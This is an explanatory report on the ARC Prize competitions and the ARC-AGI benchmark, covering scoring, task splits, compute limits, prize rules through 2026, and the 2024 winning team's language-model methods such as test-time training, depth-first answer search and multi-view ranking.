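# The ARC Prize competitions and what entries achieved under a compute cap

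## What is the ARC Prize and what does its score measure?

The ARC Prize is a yearly competition, begun in 2024, in which computer programs try to solve small visual puzzles that neither the programs nor their makers have seen before. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) published in 2019 by François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the puzzles, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems it wasn't designed or trained for. Ordinary exam questions are a poor test of this ability because a system may have been trained on very similar ones.

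Chollet launched the prize with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. According to a post by ARC Prize (2025), they thought the benchmark was important but "relatively obscure", and the contest was an experiment in getting people to work on it. They paid for the first year themselves. In January 2025 they began turning the project into a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation. Greg Kamradt, who had co-led the 2024 contest, became its president.

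Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosts the contest. Entrants upload a program, Kaggle runs it on puzzles they cannot see, and a public leaderboard shows the scores. ARC Prize lists the same three goals for 2026 as for 2025: to get more AI researchers exploring new ideas, to "open source progress towards AGI", and to speed up AGI's discovery. Because of the open-source goal, teams must publish their code to win money. Roughly 1,400 teams entered in 2024 and 1,455 in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results (Faisal, 2026), gives a 2026 figure of 8,466 teams across two Kaggle competitions.

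### One task, worked by hand

An ARC task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a test grid, or sometimes two or three, and has to apply the rule and draw the result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a toy example small enough to do on paper. The grids below are two of its example pairs and its test grid. Each digit stands for a color, and 0 is the background.

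```
Example 1        Example 2        Test

1 0     1 1      0 0     4 4      0 0     ? ?
0 0  →  1 1      4 0  →  4 4      0 8  →  ? ?
```

In the first pair, a single colored cell sits in the top left corner, and the output is a grid full of that color. In the second pair, the color and the corner are different, but the color again fills the grid. So the rule is to fill the grid with the color of the one colored cell. On the test grid, this correctly gives four 8s.

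Even in a puzzle this small, a rule can fit every example and still be wrong. In both pairs, and in a third that the guide also supplies, the colored cell is in the left column. A program could therefore infer the narrower rule "copy the color in the left column everywhere", which works for all three pairs but fails on the test grid, where the left column is empty.

Real tasks are bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colors. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes two. In an easy one from the original collection, every red cell gains yellow neighbors on its diagonals, and every blue cell gains orange neighbors above, below and to the sides. In a harder one from ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, small blocks serve as a legend that pairs colors with numbers of holes. The solver has to give each gray shape the color that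 matches its number of holes, or remove the shape if the legend has no match.

None of this requires language or facts about the world. *ARC Prize 2025*, the technical report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), says the tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which covers objects, simple whole-number arithmetic and basic topology, and which children typically have before the age of four. Each task also follows its own logic. The designers intend this to stop anyone from preparing for a particular task, although a program can train on similar ones.

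A computer stores a grid as a table of digits, so software built for text can work on these puzzles. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as several thousand grid puzzles. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are publicly available.

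Open-weight models are important in this contest because competition programs run without internet access, which rules out commercial models available only over a network. A competition program must also finish within fixed limits on hardware and time, which makes it a *capped entry*. An *uncapped system* is a model or program tested outside those limits, usually a commercial model called over the internet.

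### From grids to a percentage

An answer counts only if its height, its width and the color of every cell are correct, so an answer with one wrong cell out of 900 earns no credit. Some teams track the share of cells they get right, but only for their own guidance. The program may submit two answers for each test input, and only one has to match.

Since some tasks have several test inputs, there has to be a way of adding up. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), a paper on training open models for ARC-AGI-2, defines the score as the mean over tasks of the fraction of test inputs that the solver answers correctly. In symbols, for *T* tasks, where task *t* has *nₜ* test inputs and the program gets *cₜ* of them right:

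score = (1/*T*) × Σ (*cₜ* / *nₜ*)

A program that solves one of a task's two inputs therefore earns half the credit for that task.

The organizers' own wording is less clear. An early 2026 version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page describes a score of 1 or 0 "for that task", averaged "across all task test outputs", which could equally mean that the answer to every test input counts the same. The 2025 results rule out that reading. The teams in fourth and fifth place scored 6.67% and 6.53%, 0.14 of a percentage point apart. If every test input counted the same, two different scores would be at least about 0.6 of a point apart, because the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 have 172 test inputs and the 120 private tasks should have a similar number.

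The reported scores are consistent with averaging credit over 120 tasks. A score of 6.67% equals 8 tasks' worth of credit, and 6.53% equals 7⅚, which a program could earn by solving seven tasks completely, half of another and a third of one more. The winning 2026 score of 91.25% equals 109½ tasks. Each task is worth 0.83 of a percentage point, so a one-point lead is little more than one task.

### Public, semi-private and private tasks

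A contest about unseen puzzles needs a supply of puzzles that stay unseen. ARC Prize divides its tasks as follows.

| Version | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Anyone can download the public tasks. The training tasks show the format and the kinds of concept involved, and teams use the evaluation tasks to test their programs before submitting them. Entrants never see the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize also uses these to test commercial models. This requires sending the tasks to the companies' servers through an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet), so some could leak. The private tasks are never sent to outside companies.

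In the ARC-AGI-2 contests, the leaderboard shows scores on the semi-private tasks during the year. The private tasks are used once, after submissions close, to decide the final ranking. The ARC-AGI-1 contests used the same 100 private tasks for both the leaderboard and the final ranking.

The ARC-AGI-2 training set contains 1,000 tasks, a mixture of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and new ones, according to ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page that holds the files. Favole and colleagues also give 1,000. The 2025 technical report by Chollet and colleagues lists only 400 training tasks, all from ARC-AGI-1, but 1,000 is the right number because it matches the files.

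In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation tasks were easier than the private ones, so a good score on the public tasks could be misleading. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers first tested the puzzles on people, then sorted them so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets. A program that does much better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones has therefore probably overfitted, meaning that its makers have tuned it, knowingly or not, to the puzzles they could see.

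### What a score stands for

ARC Prize presents the benchmark as a measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems without relying on stored knowledge. Human performance is the natural comparison, and the organizers report that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, the second version. This figure means that at least two people solved each task that remained after selection and further checks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe the testing in *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced this version. Between November 2024 and May 2025 they tested 407 people, up to 34 at a time in a conference room, and paid them $115 to $150 a session plus $5 for every task they solved. A candidate task could go forward only if at least two participants had solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts.

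The 100% is therefore the group's combined result. Individual participants solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, well short of the 85% target the organizers set for programs. The 66% is itself a rough guide, because looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so people who gave up early lowered the average. There is even less evidence for ARC-AGI-1, where two people tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%.

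The best entry in the first contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks. When the organizers later pooled all of that year's submissions, together they had solved 49%, mostly by brute-force program search, in which a computer tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces the examples. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of ARC-AGI-1 might be solvable with enough computing power and little of the abstract reasoning they wanted to measure. That seems a fair reading, and it weakens the case for treating an ARC-AGI-1 score as a direct measure of intelligence. For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers removed every task that a 2020 entry had solved from the evaluation sets and wrote new tasks that combine several interacting rules.

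The same program can therefore score very differently on the two versions. On the semi-private tasks, the 2024 winner scored 56.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and the 2020 winner scored 17.0% and 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as little better than noise. The top score fell between 2024 and 2025 because the puzzles were harder, so the drop isn't evidence that the programs got worse.

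### The contests from 2020 to 2026

The ARC Prize followed three smaller competitions. Chollet ran the first on Kaggle in 2020, with $20,000 in prizes. Lab42, a Swiss research non-profit, joined him for two "ARCathons" in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. The 2024 ARC Prize offered $1.1 million, including the first Grand Prize, the largest award. Through 2025, winning the Grand Prize required a score of 85% on the private tasks within the computing limit.

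ARC Prize's published history lists Michael Hodel as the 2022 winner but gives no score. In 2024, a team called MindsAI reached 55.5%, the highest score that year, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code.

In 2026 the contest had two puzzle tracks, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games whose rules and goals the program has to discover by playing. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had the highest score and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported. The separate Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

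| Year | Test set | Top prize-eligible score | Grand Prize won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | None before 2024 |
| 2022 | ARC-AGI-1 | No score in ARC Prize's history | None before 2024 |
| 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 30% (two teams tied) | None before 2024 |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | No |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | No |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Yes |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | No |

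## What do the rules demand, and how much computing do they allow?

An ARC Prize entry is a notebook, a file of code that Kaggle runs offline on its own machines. Everything the program needs, including the weights of any language model it uses, must be available before the run begins. The program then has twelve hours to answer all the hidden puzzles.

The time limit has stayed the same since 2024, but the hardware has changed. *ARC Prize 2024*, the technical report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), reports that programs ran on a single NVIDIA P100. The P100 is a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations at once and is the usual hardware for language models. For 2025 the organizers provided four newer NVIDIA L4 GPUs, and entrants in the ARC-AGI-2 track had the same machine in 2026.

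| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (ARC-AGI-2 track) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One P100 GPU | Four L4 GPUs | Four L4 GPUs |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Hidden tasks in one run | 100 | 240 | 240 |
| Live leaderboard | Private tasks | Semi-private tasks | Semi-private tasks |
| Final ranking | The same private tasks | Private tasks | Private tasks |
| Deadline for publishing code | Before claiming a prize | Before seeing the private score | Before seeing the private score |
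| Prizes for top scores | $50,000 | $50,000 | $275,000 |
| Grand Prize | $600,000 for reaching 85% | $700,000 for reaching 85% | $275,000 for the best write-up |
| Separate bonus for 85% | None | None | $150,000 |

Since 2025, each run has covered both hidden sets, the 120 semi-private tasks and the 120 private ones. Entrants don't see the private score until the contest closes, which limits what they can learn about the private tasks from repeated submissions.

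Kaggle enforces the time limit. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen Minh Thang and Trinh Thi Phuong describe a run they had set to finish after 12 hours and 15 minutes. Kaggle stopped it and returned no score, and they set their later runs to stop at 11 hours and 50 minutes.

### The prizes, and a change of plan in 2026

The Grand Prize got nearly all the attention in 2024 and 2025, but no team came close to the 85% score it required. The prizes teams won were much smaller, with $25,000 for the top score each year. Under the 2025 rules, up to five teams scoring above 85% would have split the $700,000 Grand Prize. Nobody qualified, so the organizers carried the money forward.

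ARC Prize raised the total prize money to $2 million for 2026 and divided it among three tracks: $700,000 for ARC-AGI-2, $850,000 for games and $450,000 for papers. The rules for the games and paper tracks are in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* and *Paper Prize*, respectively.

ARC Prize announced new terms for ARC-AGI-2 before the contest opened in March. This would be the benchmark's last year in an official Kaggle competition, so the Grand Prize would go to the top score even if nobody reached 85%. First place would earn $425,000 if the winner published the code and met some other conditions. The first eligible program to reach 85% would earn another $200,000.

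By June, ARC Prize had replaced this plan. The top eight teams would share $275,000, with $75,000 for first place. The Grand Prize, now also $275,000, would go to the best written account of a solution, which judges would mark from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria. The bonus for reaching 85% fell to $150,000. The top scorer could therefore miss the Grand Prize, but EconoTimes reported that Chen, the top scorer, won it.

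Under the June terms, a score of 85% earned only the bonus, which the four teams that scored above 85% shared. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* describes 85% as the score needed for the Grand Prize, but that was the rule through 2025.

### Twelve hours in tokens

The limit restricts how much text a model can generate, which matters because many recent language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Thang and Phuong ran Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on the contest hardware and got about 490 tokens a second from the four GPUs together. They estimated the number of hidden test inputs from the public evaluation tasks, which have 1.43 test inputs each on average.

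```
490 tokens per second × 43,200 seconds  ≈ 21 million tokens
240 tasks × 1.43 test inputs per task   ≈ 340 test inputs
21 million tokens ÷ 340 test inputs     ≈ 62,000 tokens per test input
```

The largest possible answer is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, which takes about 900 tokens at one token per cell. That leaves about 61,000 of the 62,000 tokens for reasoning, enough text to fill a short novel.

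A limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt is still too low for many of the puzzles. When Thang and Phuong tested the model with that limit on the public evaluation tasks, it finished 176 of its 344 attempts, and 109 of those were correct. In the other 168, their software cut off the reasoning at the limit and made the model answer, and only 14 of those answers were correct.

The rules allow two answers per test input, but the compute budget is too small for two long attempts at each. Two attempts of 64,000 tokens per input could take 43 million tokens in total, about twice what is available, and two of 88,000 could take 60 million. Thang and Phuong tried both settings on the hidden tasks. The 64,000-token setting scored 26.81% on the semi-private set. The 88,000-token setting scored only 18.89%, because the longer attempts left many inputs without an answer.

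They did better by starting a first attempt on every input before starting any second attempts, with a limit of 56,000 tokens for each first attempt and 32,000 for each second. The first attempts could use at most about 19 million of the 21 million tokens. This schedule, along with fine-tuning and several other changes, brought the score to 44.03%.

Memory is the other limit. Each L4 has 24 gigabytes, which must hold the model's weights and a cache of intermediate results for every attempt in progress. Thang and Phuong also tried a model with 125 billion parameters. Even compressed, its weights left so little room that the machine could at first work on only four attempts at once. It produced 164 tokens a second, a third of the smaller model's speed.

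Some methods use very little of the twelve-hour limit. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It attempts all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, and it scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks. Its makers also ran the 2025 winner's model in the remaining time, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

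### The same budget in dollars

In the 2025 rules, Chollet and colleagues valued the computing for one run at about $50. Four GPUs running for twelve hours use 48 GPU-hours, so the rate is a little over a dollar per GPU-hour.

The organizers have published conflicting figures for the cost per task. ARC Prize put the cost of the winning 2025 entry at $0.20 per task, but its *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* described the Kaggle limit as a "$50 compute budget for 120 evaluation tasks", or $0.42 per task. The lower figure is right because the $50 covers a run of 240 tasks, or $0.21 per task. By September 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentioned only "competition-specific compute constraints", with no dollar amount.

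The 2025 rules also tied the Grand Prize to a cost of roughly $2.50 per task, or $600 for a full run, which doesn't match the other two figures. This requirement had no practical effect because an entry could never use more than the machine provided.

In 2024 the organizers valued a run at $10, or $0.10 for each of the 100 tasks. They said the 2025 hardware had twice the computing power of the 2024 hardware. That doubling matches the rise in value per task, from $0.10 to $0.21, much better than the rise per run, from $10 to $50.

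These estimates are close to commercial prices. If $50 buys 21 million tokens from Qwen3.8-27B, a million tokens cost about $2.40. According to Thang and Phuong, the listed price was $2.55 per million output tokens when ARC Prize tested the same model without the twelve-hour limit, and the test cost $0.45 per task. So for a model of this size, the contest provides computing worth a little under half the cost of a run without the time limit.

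### Why limit computing and cut off the internet?

The main argument for limiting compute is that many methods score higher simply by running longer. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry for uncapped systems used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, to write thousands of small programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. It scored 43% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues estimated that a similar method could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. They concluded that a score depends on the compute budget as well as the method.

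The 100 million figure is an uncertain extrapolation, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Thang and Phuong's results also support the conclusion, since a single model's score changed a great deal with how they divided its tokens.

The organizers consider efficiency part of intelligence, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. A fixed machine also suits the individual researchers and small teams the contest is aimed at.

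The internet ban protects the private tasks from leaks, which is the reason Chollet and colleagues give for it in their ARC-AGI-2 paper. It also excludes the strongest commercial models unless their makers release the weights.

### The leaderboard for systems outside the limit

Commercial models have their own leaderboard, which in 2024 was called ARC-AGI-Pub and carried no prizes. Entrants could use the internet and spend up to $10,000 on commercial models, about 1,000 times the value of a Kaggle run. ARC Prize paid the fees when it checked a high score.

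The organizers scored these systems on both the semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, and treated a gap of more than ten percentage points between the two scores as a sign of overfitting.

The current leaderboard has kept the spending limit and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. A system that spent all of that on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 would spend about $83 per task, or 400 times what a Kaggle entry gets. Unanswered tasks count as wrong.

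Even $10,000 can be too little to test a model on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had a preview of its o3 model tested on the benchmark in late 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that this cost $200 per task at the cheaper setting and $20,000 per task at the more expensive one. At those rates, 100 tasks would cost $20,000 at the cheaper setting and $2 million at the other.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is a separate list where people can post their own results. ARC Prize checks these results only in exceptional cases and otherwise leaves the checking to the community, so the results are weaker evidence than the verified scores.

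### The cost of training

The $0.21 per task covers only the twelve-hour test. Before that, a team may train its model for any length of time on any hardware. The NVIDIA researchers who won in 2025 first trained their model on 3.26 million examples, and none of that training counts toward the limit. NVIDIA presented the entry as an economical system that beat far larger and more expensive models, which is fair if we count only the cost of running it.

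Even a small team can use a lot of computing during development. Thang and Phuong made 189 runs on the hidden tasks. At $50 each, those runs would be worth up to $9,450, roughly the most that an uncapped system may spend on its test. Training the version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 44.03% cost much less, taking about seven hours on one large GPU. Neither figure includes the cost of creating the original Qwen3.8-27B.

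Leaving out training matters less when comparing the cost per task of capped and uncapped systems, because that figure excludes training for commercial models too. It matters more for the claim that the contest measures efficiency. Chollet defines intelligence as learning new skills efficiently, but the limit ignores everything a model learned before the test, so it can measure only how much computing a trained system needs to answer new puzzles.

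### Publishing the code

The organizers set up the prize to reward people who share their code because the leading AI companies no longer publish most of their research, Chollet and colleagues wrote in their 2024 report. ARC Prize describes this as an exchange in which entrants get private testing, publicity and a chance at the money, and everyone else gets the methods.

Since 2025, teams have had to release everything they wrote themselves under a public-domain-style license such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse the work, even commercially, without giving credit. Code and models they take from others may carry stricter open-source licenses, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3, as long as those licenses allow public sharing. This allows teams to build on open-weight models.

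MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, finished the 2024 contest with a score of 55.5%, two points ahead of a team called the ARChitects. MindsAI chose not to publish its solution, so the ARChitects took first place and the $25,000 prize. In 2023, MindsAI had pioneered test-time training for ARC puzzles, a method that updates a model's weights on a task's examples before the model answers that task.

The 2024 rules made it easy for MindsAI to keep its method secret. The live leaderboard showed scores on the private tasks, so the team already knew its result and could point to it in public, and it gave up only a fairly small prize. Chollet and colleagues still credit MindsAI with inspiring many other teams to develop their own versions of the idea, and some of those teams published theirs.

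In 2025 the organizers began requiring teams to publish their code before seeing their private score, so that no team could get the official result and then keep its code private. A team could still quote its semi-private score from the live leaderboard without publishing, and the organizers had matched the two sets for difficulty. For 2026, ARC Prize said it would remove a team from the competition if it was eligible for a prize and did not publish.

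MindsAI returned in 2025, published its work and finished third with 12.64% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that every winning entry that year was open. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new rule, since MindsAI could have returned for other reasons.

A wider worry was that the prize would never attract well-funded companies. The organizers knew of at least seven such startups working on the puzzles in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) admitted when announcing that year's winners that its incentives were "not quite compatible with these types of teams" and gave MindsAI as the example. A $25,000 prize means little to a company that has raised millions and whose main asset may be the method it would have to give away.

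The worry was only partly justified. The large AI companies have not entered their best models, which they could do only by releasing the weights. But NVIDIA's researchers published their 2025 entry, and Tufa Labs, one of the funded startups the organizers named in 2024, has also made its code open. Tufa Labs took second place on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 and won the games track.

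## How did the 2024 winners reach 53.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1?

In 2024, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries over about five months, according to ARC Prize. Five teams won prizes for their scores on the 100 private tasks.

| Place | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
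| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI's unpublished program scored 55.5% but was not eligible.

The ARChitects, Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann, wrote about their system twice. *The LLM ARChitect* describes the contest entry. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), they tested a later version with slightly different settings and measured its parts in more detail.

Both versions use a language model that writes the output grid directly, which researchers call transduction. The alternative is induction, in which a solver writes the rule, usually as a short program, and then runs it on the test grid.

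### A vocabulary of 64 tokens

The team started from Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, an open-weight NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to run on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, so they compressed each weight to four bits, which reduced the weights to about 4 gigabytes in total.

Language models of this kind have vocabularies of more than 120,000 tokens, and some of those tokens stand for several digits at once. A row of cells such as 1000 might become the token "100" followed by the token "0", which hides the fact that the row has four cells. The ARChitects cut the vocabulary to 64 tokens: ten digits for the colors, a line break, the letters I and O to mark inputs and outputs, 48 other letters, and three control tokens. In this format, the first example of the toy puzzle shown earlier looks like this:

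```
I10
00
O11
11
```

The other 48 letters appear once, at the start of the task. They contain no information about the puzzle, but adding them slightly improved the results. Franzen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to use these positions as working space.

A 30-by-30 grid takes 930 tokens in this format, including line breaks. A task with three example pairs and one test pair of that size needs about 7,500 tokens, just under the 8,000 that the team required a model to handle at once.

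### Training before the contest

The 400 public training tasks are a small training set for a language model. Michael Hodel, a member of MindsAI, had already written Re-ARC, which has a generator for each task that produces new grids obeying the same rule. The ARChitects used 294,400 examples from Re-ARC, 51,200 made from the public evaluation tasks, and 22,528 from ConceptARC, a separate set of 176 similar puzzles.

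The winners multiplied the data through augmentation, which means making new versions of each task by transforming all its grids in the same way. A program can rotate or reflect the grids, swap the colors, or reorder the examples, and the underlying rule still holds. Rotation and reflection give eight combinations, so even with the background color fixed, a task with three examples has up to 8 × 9! × 3! versions, or about 17 million.

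The team also trained a model on a mixture that included 200,000 synthetic tasks from ARC-Heavy, which other researchers had generated with language models. This model scored 56.5% on the private tasks, but the run finished after the deadline and did not count. The extra three points may have come from the synthetic tasks, but this is uncertain because each model was run only once and the new mixture also had fewer Re-ARC examples.

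### Test-time training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so the same weights handle every puzzle, although examples in a prompt can influence the answer. Test-time training continues to adjust the weights after the program receives the hidden tasks.

Training requires questions with known answers, and the program doesn't have the answer to the test grid. It does have the outputs of the example pairs, so it can hold one pair back and treat it as a practice test. A task with three examples gives three exercises:

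| Pairs shown in full | Practice question | Known answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Input 3 | Output 3 |
| 1 and 3 | Input 2 | Output 2 |
| 2 and 3 | Input 1 | Output 1 |

For each exercise, the model assigns a probability to the correct output grid. Training changes the weights in small steps that raise these probabilities. In symbols, if *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the input and output of pair *i*, each step reduces

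loss = − log P(*y₃* | pairs 1 and 2, *x₃*) − log P(*y₂* | pairs 1 and 3, *x₂*) − log P(*y₁* | pairs 2 and 3, *x₁*)

The loss would be zero if the model gave every held-back output a probability of 1. After the last step, the program gives the model all three pairs and the real test input.

With only three exercises, a model could memorize the answers, so augmentation turns them into thousands. It can also discourage a wrong rule that happens to fit the examples. In the toy puzzle, "copy the left column" fails on mirrored versions of the examples, while the right rule still works.

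The ARChitects' model processes text from left to right, so in a single pass through a task it predicts several outputs, each from the pairs before it. If the pairs come in the order 2, 3, 1, the model predicts output 3 from pair 2 and then output 1 from pairs 2 and 3. Shuffling the pairs changes which output it predicts last.

Updating all 8 billion weights would take too much memory, so the ARChitects used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In place of a table of weights *W*, the model uses *W* + *BA*, and training changes only *B* and *A*. Suppose *W* is 4,000 by 4,000, or 16 million numbers. With an adapter of rank 64, *B* is 4,000 by 64 and *A* is 64 by 4,000, which leaves 512,000 numbers to train, about 3% as many. The team used rank 256 before the contest and rank 64 on Kaggle, where time and memory were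 tighter.

In the contest, the winners split the 100 hidden tasks into two halves, trained one adapter on each half rather than one per task, and ran the halves side by side on two NVIDIA T4 GPUs. (The organizers' report on 2024 mentions only a P100, but the T4s were evidently also available.) Training took about 5 hours and 20 minutes of the twelve hours allowed. Additional training on each task separately raised the score slightly, but not enough to justify the time.

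The later version does train a new adapter for every task, which takes 64 steps and an average of 51 seconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU.

### Searching for every likely answer

The trained model produces a grid one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The simplest method, greedy sampling, always takes the most likely next token. This produces one answer, and a single early mistake can ruin it. Another method is to generate several answers, choosing each token at random according to its probability. If the correct grid has a probability of 10%, ten random samples will miss it about 35% of the time. They may also produce the same wrong grid repeatedly.

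The ARChitects wrote a depth-first search that finds every output above a chosen probability. The program builds a grid one token at a time, multiplying the token probabilities as it goes. When the product falls below the threshold, the program returns to the last choice and tries the next option.

For example, suppose the threshold is 9%, and the first cell has a 70% chance of being red and a 30% chance of being blue. If it is blue, the second cell has a 75% chance of being blue and a 25% chance of being green. Blue followed by blue has a probability of 22.5%, so the search continues. Blue followed by green has a probability of 7.5%, so the search drops it without filling in the rest of the grid. This can't discard a grid that belongs on the list, because the product of the cell probabilities never rises as the grid grows.

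The probabilities of all complete grids add up to at most 100%, so no more than 11 grids can each exceed 9%. The program repeats the search on 8 to 16 augmented versions of the task, converts the results back to the original colors and orientation, and merges duplicates.

Franzen and colleagues compared this search with other methods on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, using 16 versions of each task:

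| Method | Correct grid among candidates | Candidates per task | Search time (hours:minutes) | Solved after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 70.8% | 6.7 | 9:39 | 67.6% |
| Random, 4 samples per version | 77.3% | 17.6 | 39:47 | 70.8% |
| Beam search, 4 beams | 79.0% | 34.7 | 37:36 | 71.6% |
| Depth-first, 9% threshold | 76.0% | 9.3 | 9:32 | 71.6% |
| Depth-first, 0.5% threshold | 83.5% | 84.7 | 80:56 | 71.8% |

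Beam search develops several partial grids at once. It solved as many tasks as the depth-first search, but it took four times as long and used about twice the memory. Some of the extra time may come from the software, because the library used for the other methods did not support beam search.

Lowering the threshold from 9% to 0.5% put the correct grid on the list for another 7.5% of tasks, but the program solved only 0.2% more because the list had grown to 85 grids and it was hard to pick the right one.

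In the contest, thresholds of up to 20% worked better than the lower values that suited the public tasks, and saved time. The team learned this from the 2024 leaderboard, which showed scores on the private tasks.

### Choosing the answer that holds up in every view

With only two answers allowed, the program has to rank its candidates. The most obvious ranking uses the probability from the search, but the model sometimes gives a high probability to a wrong grid. The ARChitects' solution was to score each candidate again under several augmented versions of the task, or views, and multiply the results:

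score(*s*) = P(φ₁(*s*) | φ₁(*p*)) × P(φ₂(*s*) | φ₂(*p*)) × … × P(φₘ(*s*) | φₘ(*p*))

Here *p* is the task, *s* is a candidate answer, and each φ is a transformation, such as a quarter turn or a swap of colors, applied to both the task and the candidate. The two highest-scoring candidates become the submitted answers.

The following example uses invented probabilities for two candidates and three views.

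| View | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Recolored | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Quarter turn | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| **Product** | **0.003** | **0.030** |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Candidate A has the higher average and is more likely in two of the three views. B's score is still ten times higher because A is very unlikely in the view rotated a quarter turn. With only two candidates, the program could submit both, but it usually has more to choose from.

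Turning a grid can make such a difference because the model receives it as a single line of text. Neighboring cells in a row stay next to each other in the text, but neighboring cells in a column may be 30 tokens apart. Franzen and colleagues noticed that the model gave low probabilities to some correct answers with important vertical lines. The same answers were much easier for the model once the lines were horizontal.

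The winners tested the ranking rules on 100 public evaluation tasks held out of training. Ranking by the probability from a single view solved 60.5 tasks, averaging the probabilities from eight views solved 65, and multiplying them solved 72.5. The extra scoring took 17 minutes on an H100, a data-center GPU. In later tests on all 400 tasks, multiplying solved 71.6% and averaging solved 66.6%.

There is also a mathematical argument for multiplying. Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the geometric mean, which gives the combined distribution

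P̄(*s*) = (1/*Z*) × [P₁(*s*) × P₂(*s*) × … × Pₘ(*s*)]^(1/*m*)

where *Pⱼ* is the model's distribution in view *j* and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true one, *P*. Franzen and colleagues use a known result:

KL(*P* ‖ P̄) = average of KL(*P* ‖ *Pⱼ*) over the views + log *Z*

*Z* is never greater than 1, so log *Z* is zero or negative. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the individual views are on average, and it gains more when they disagree. This proves that combining views beats picking one at random, but the evidence that multiplying beats averaging comes only from the test results. If just one view gives the correct answer a probability close to zero, multiplying will probably make the program reject that answer.

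The project page for *Product of Experts with LLMs* concludes that LLMs are better at evaluating solutions than at generating them. The results mostly support this. At the 9% threshold, the program found the correct grid for 76.0% of tasks and solved 71.6%. Without test-time training, the method also solved 53% of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and chose the correct grid every time the search had found it, though a Sudoku solution is unusually easy to check.

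### How much each part contributed

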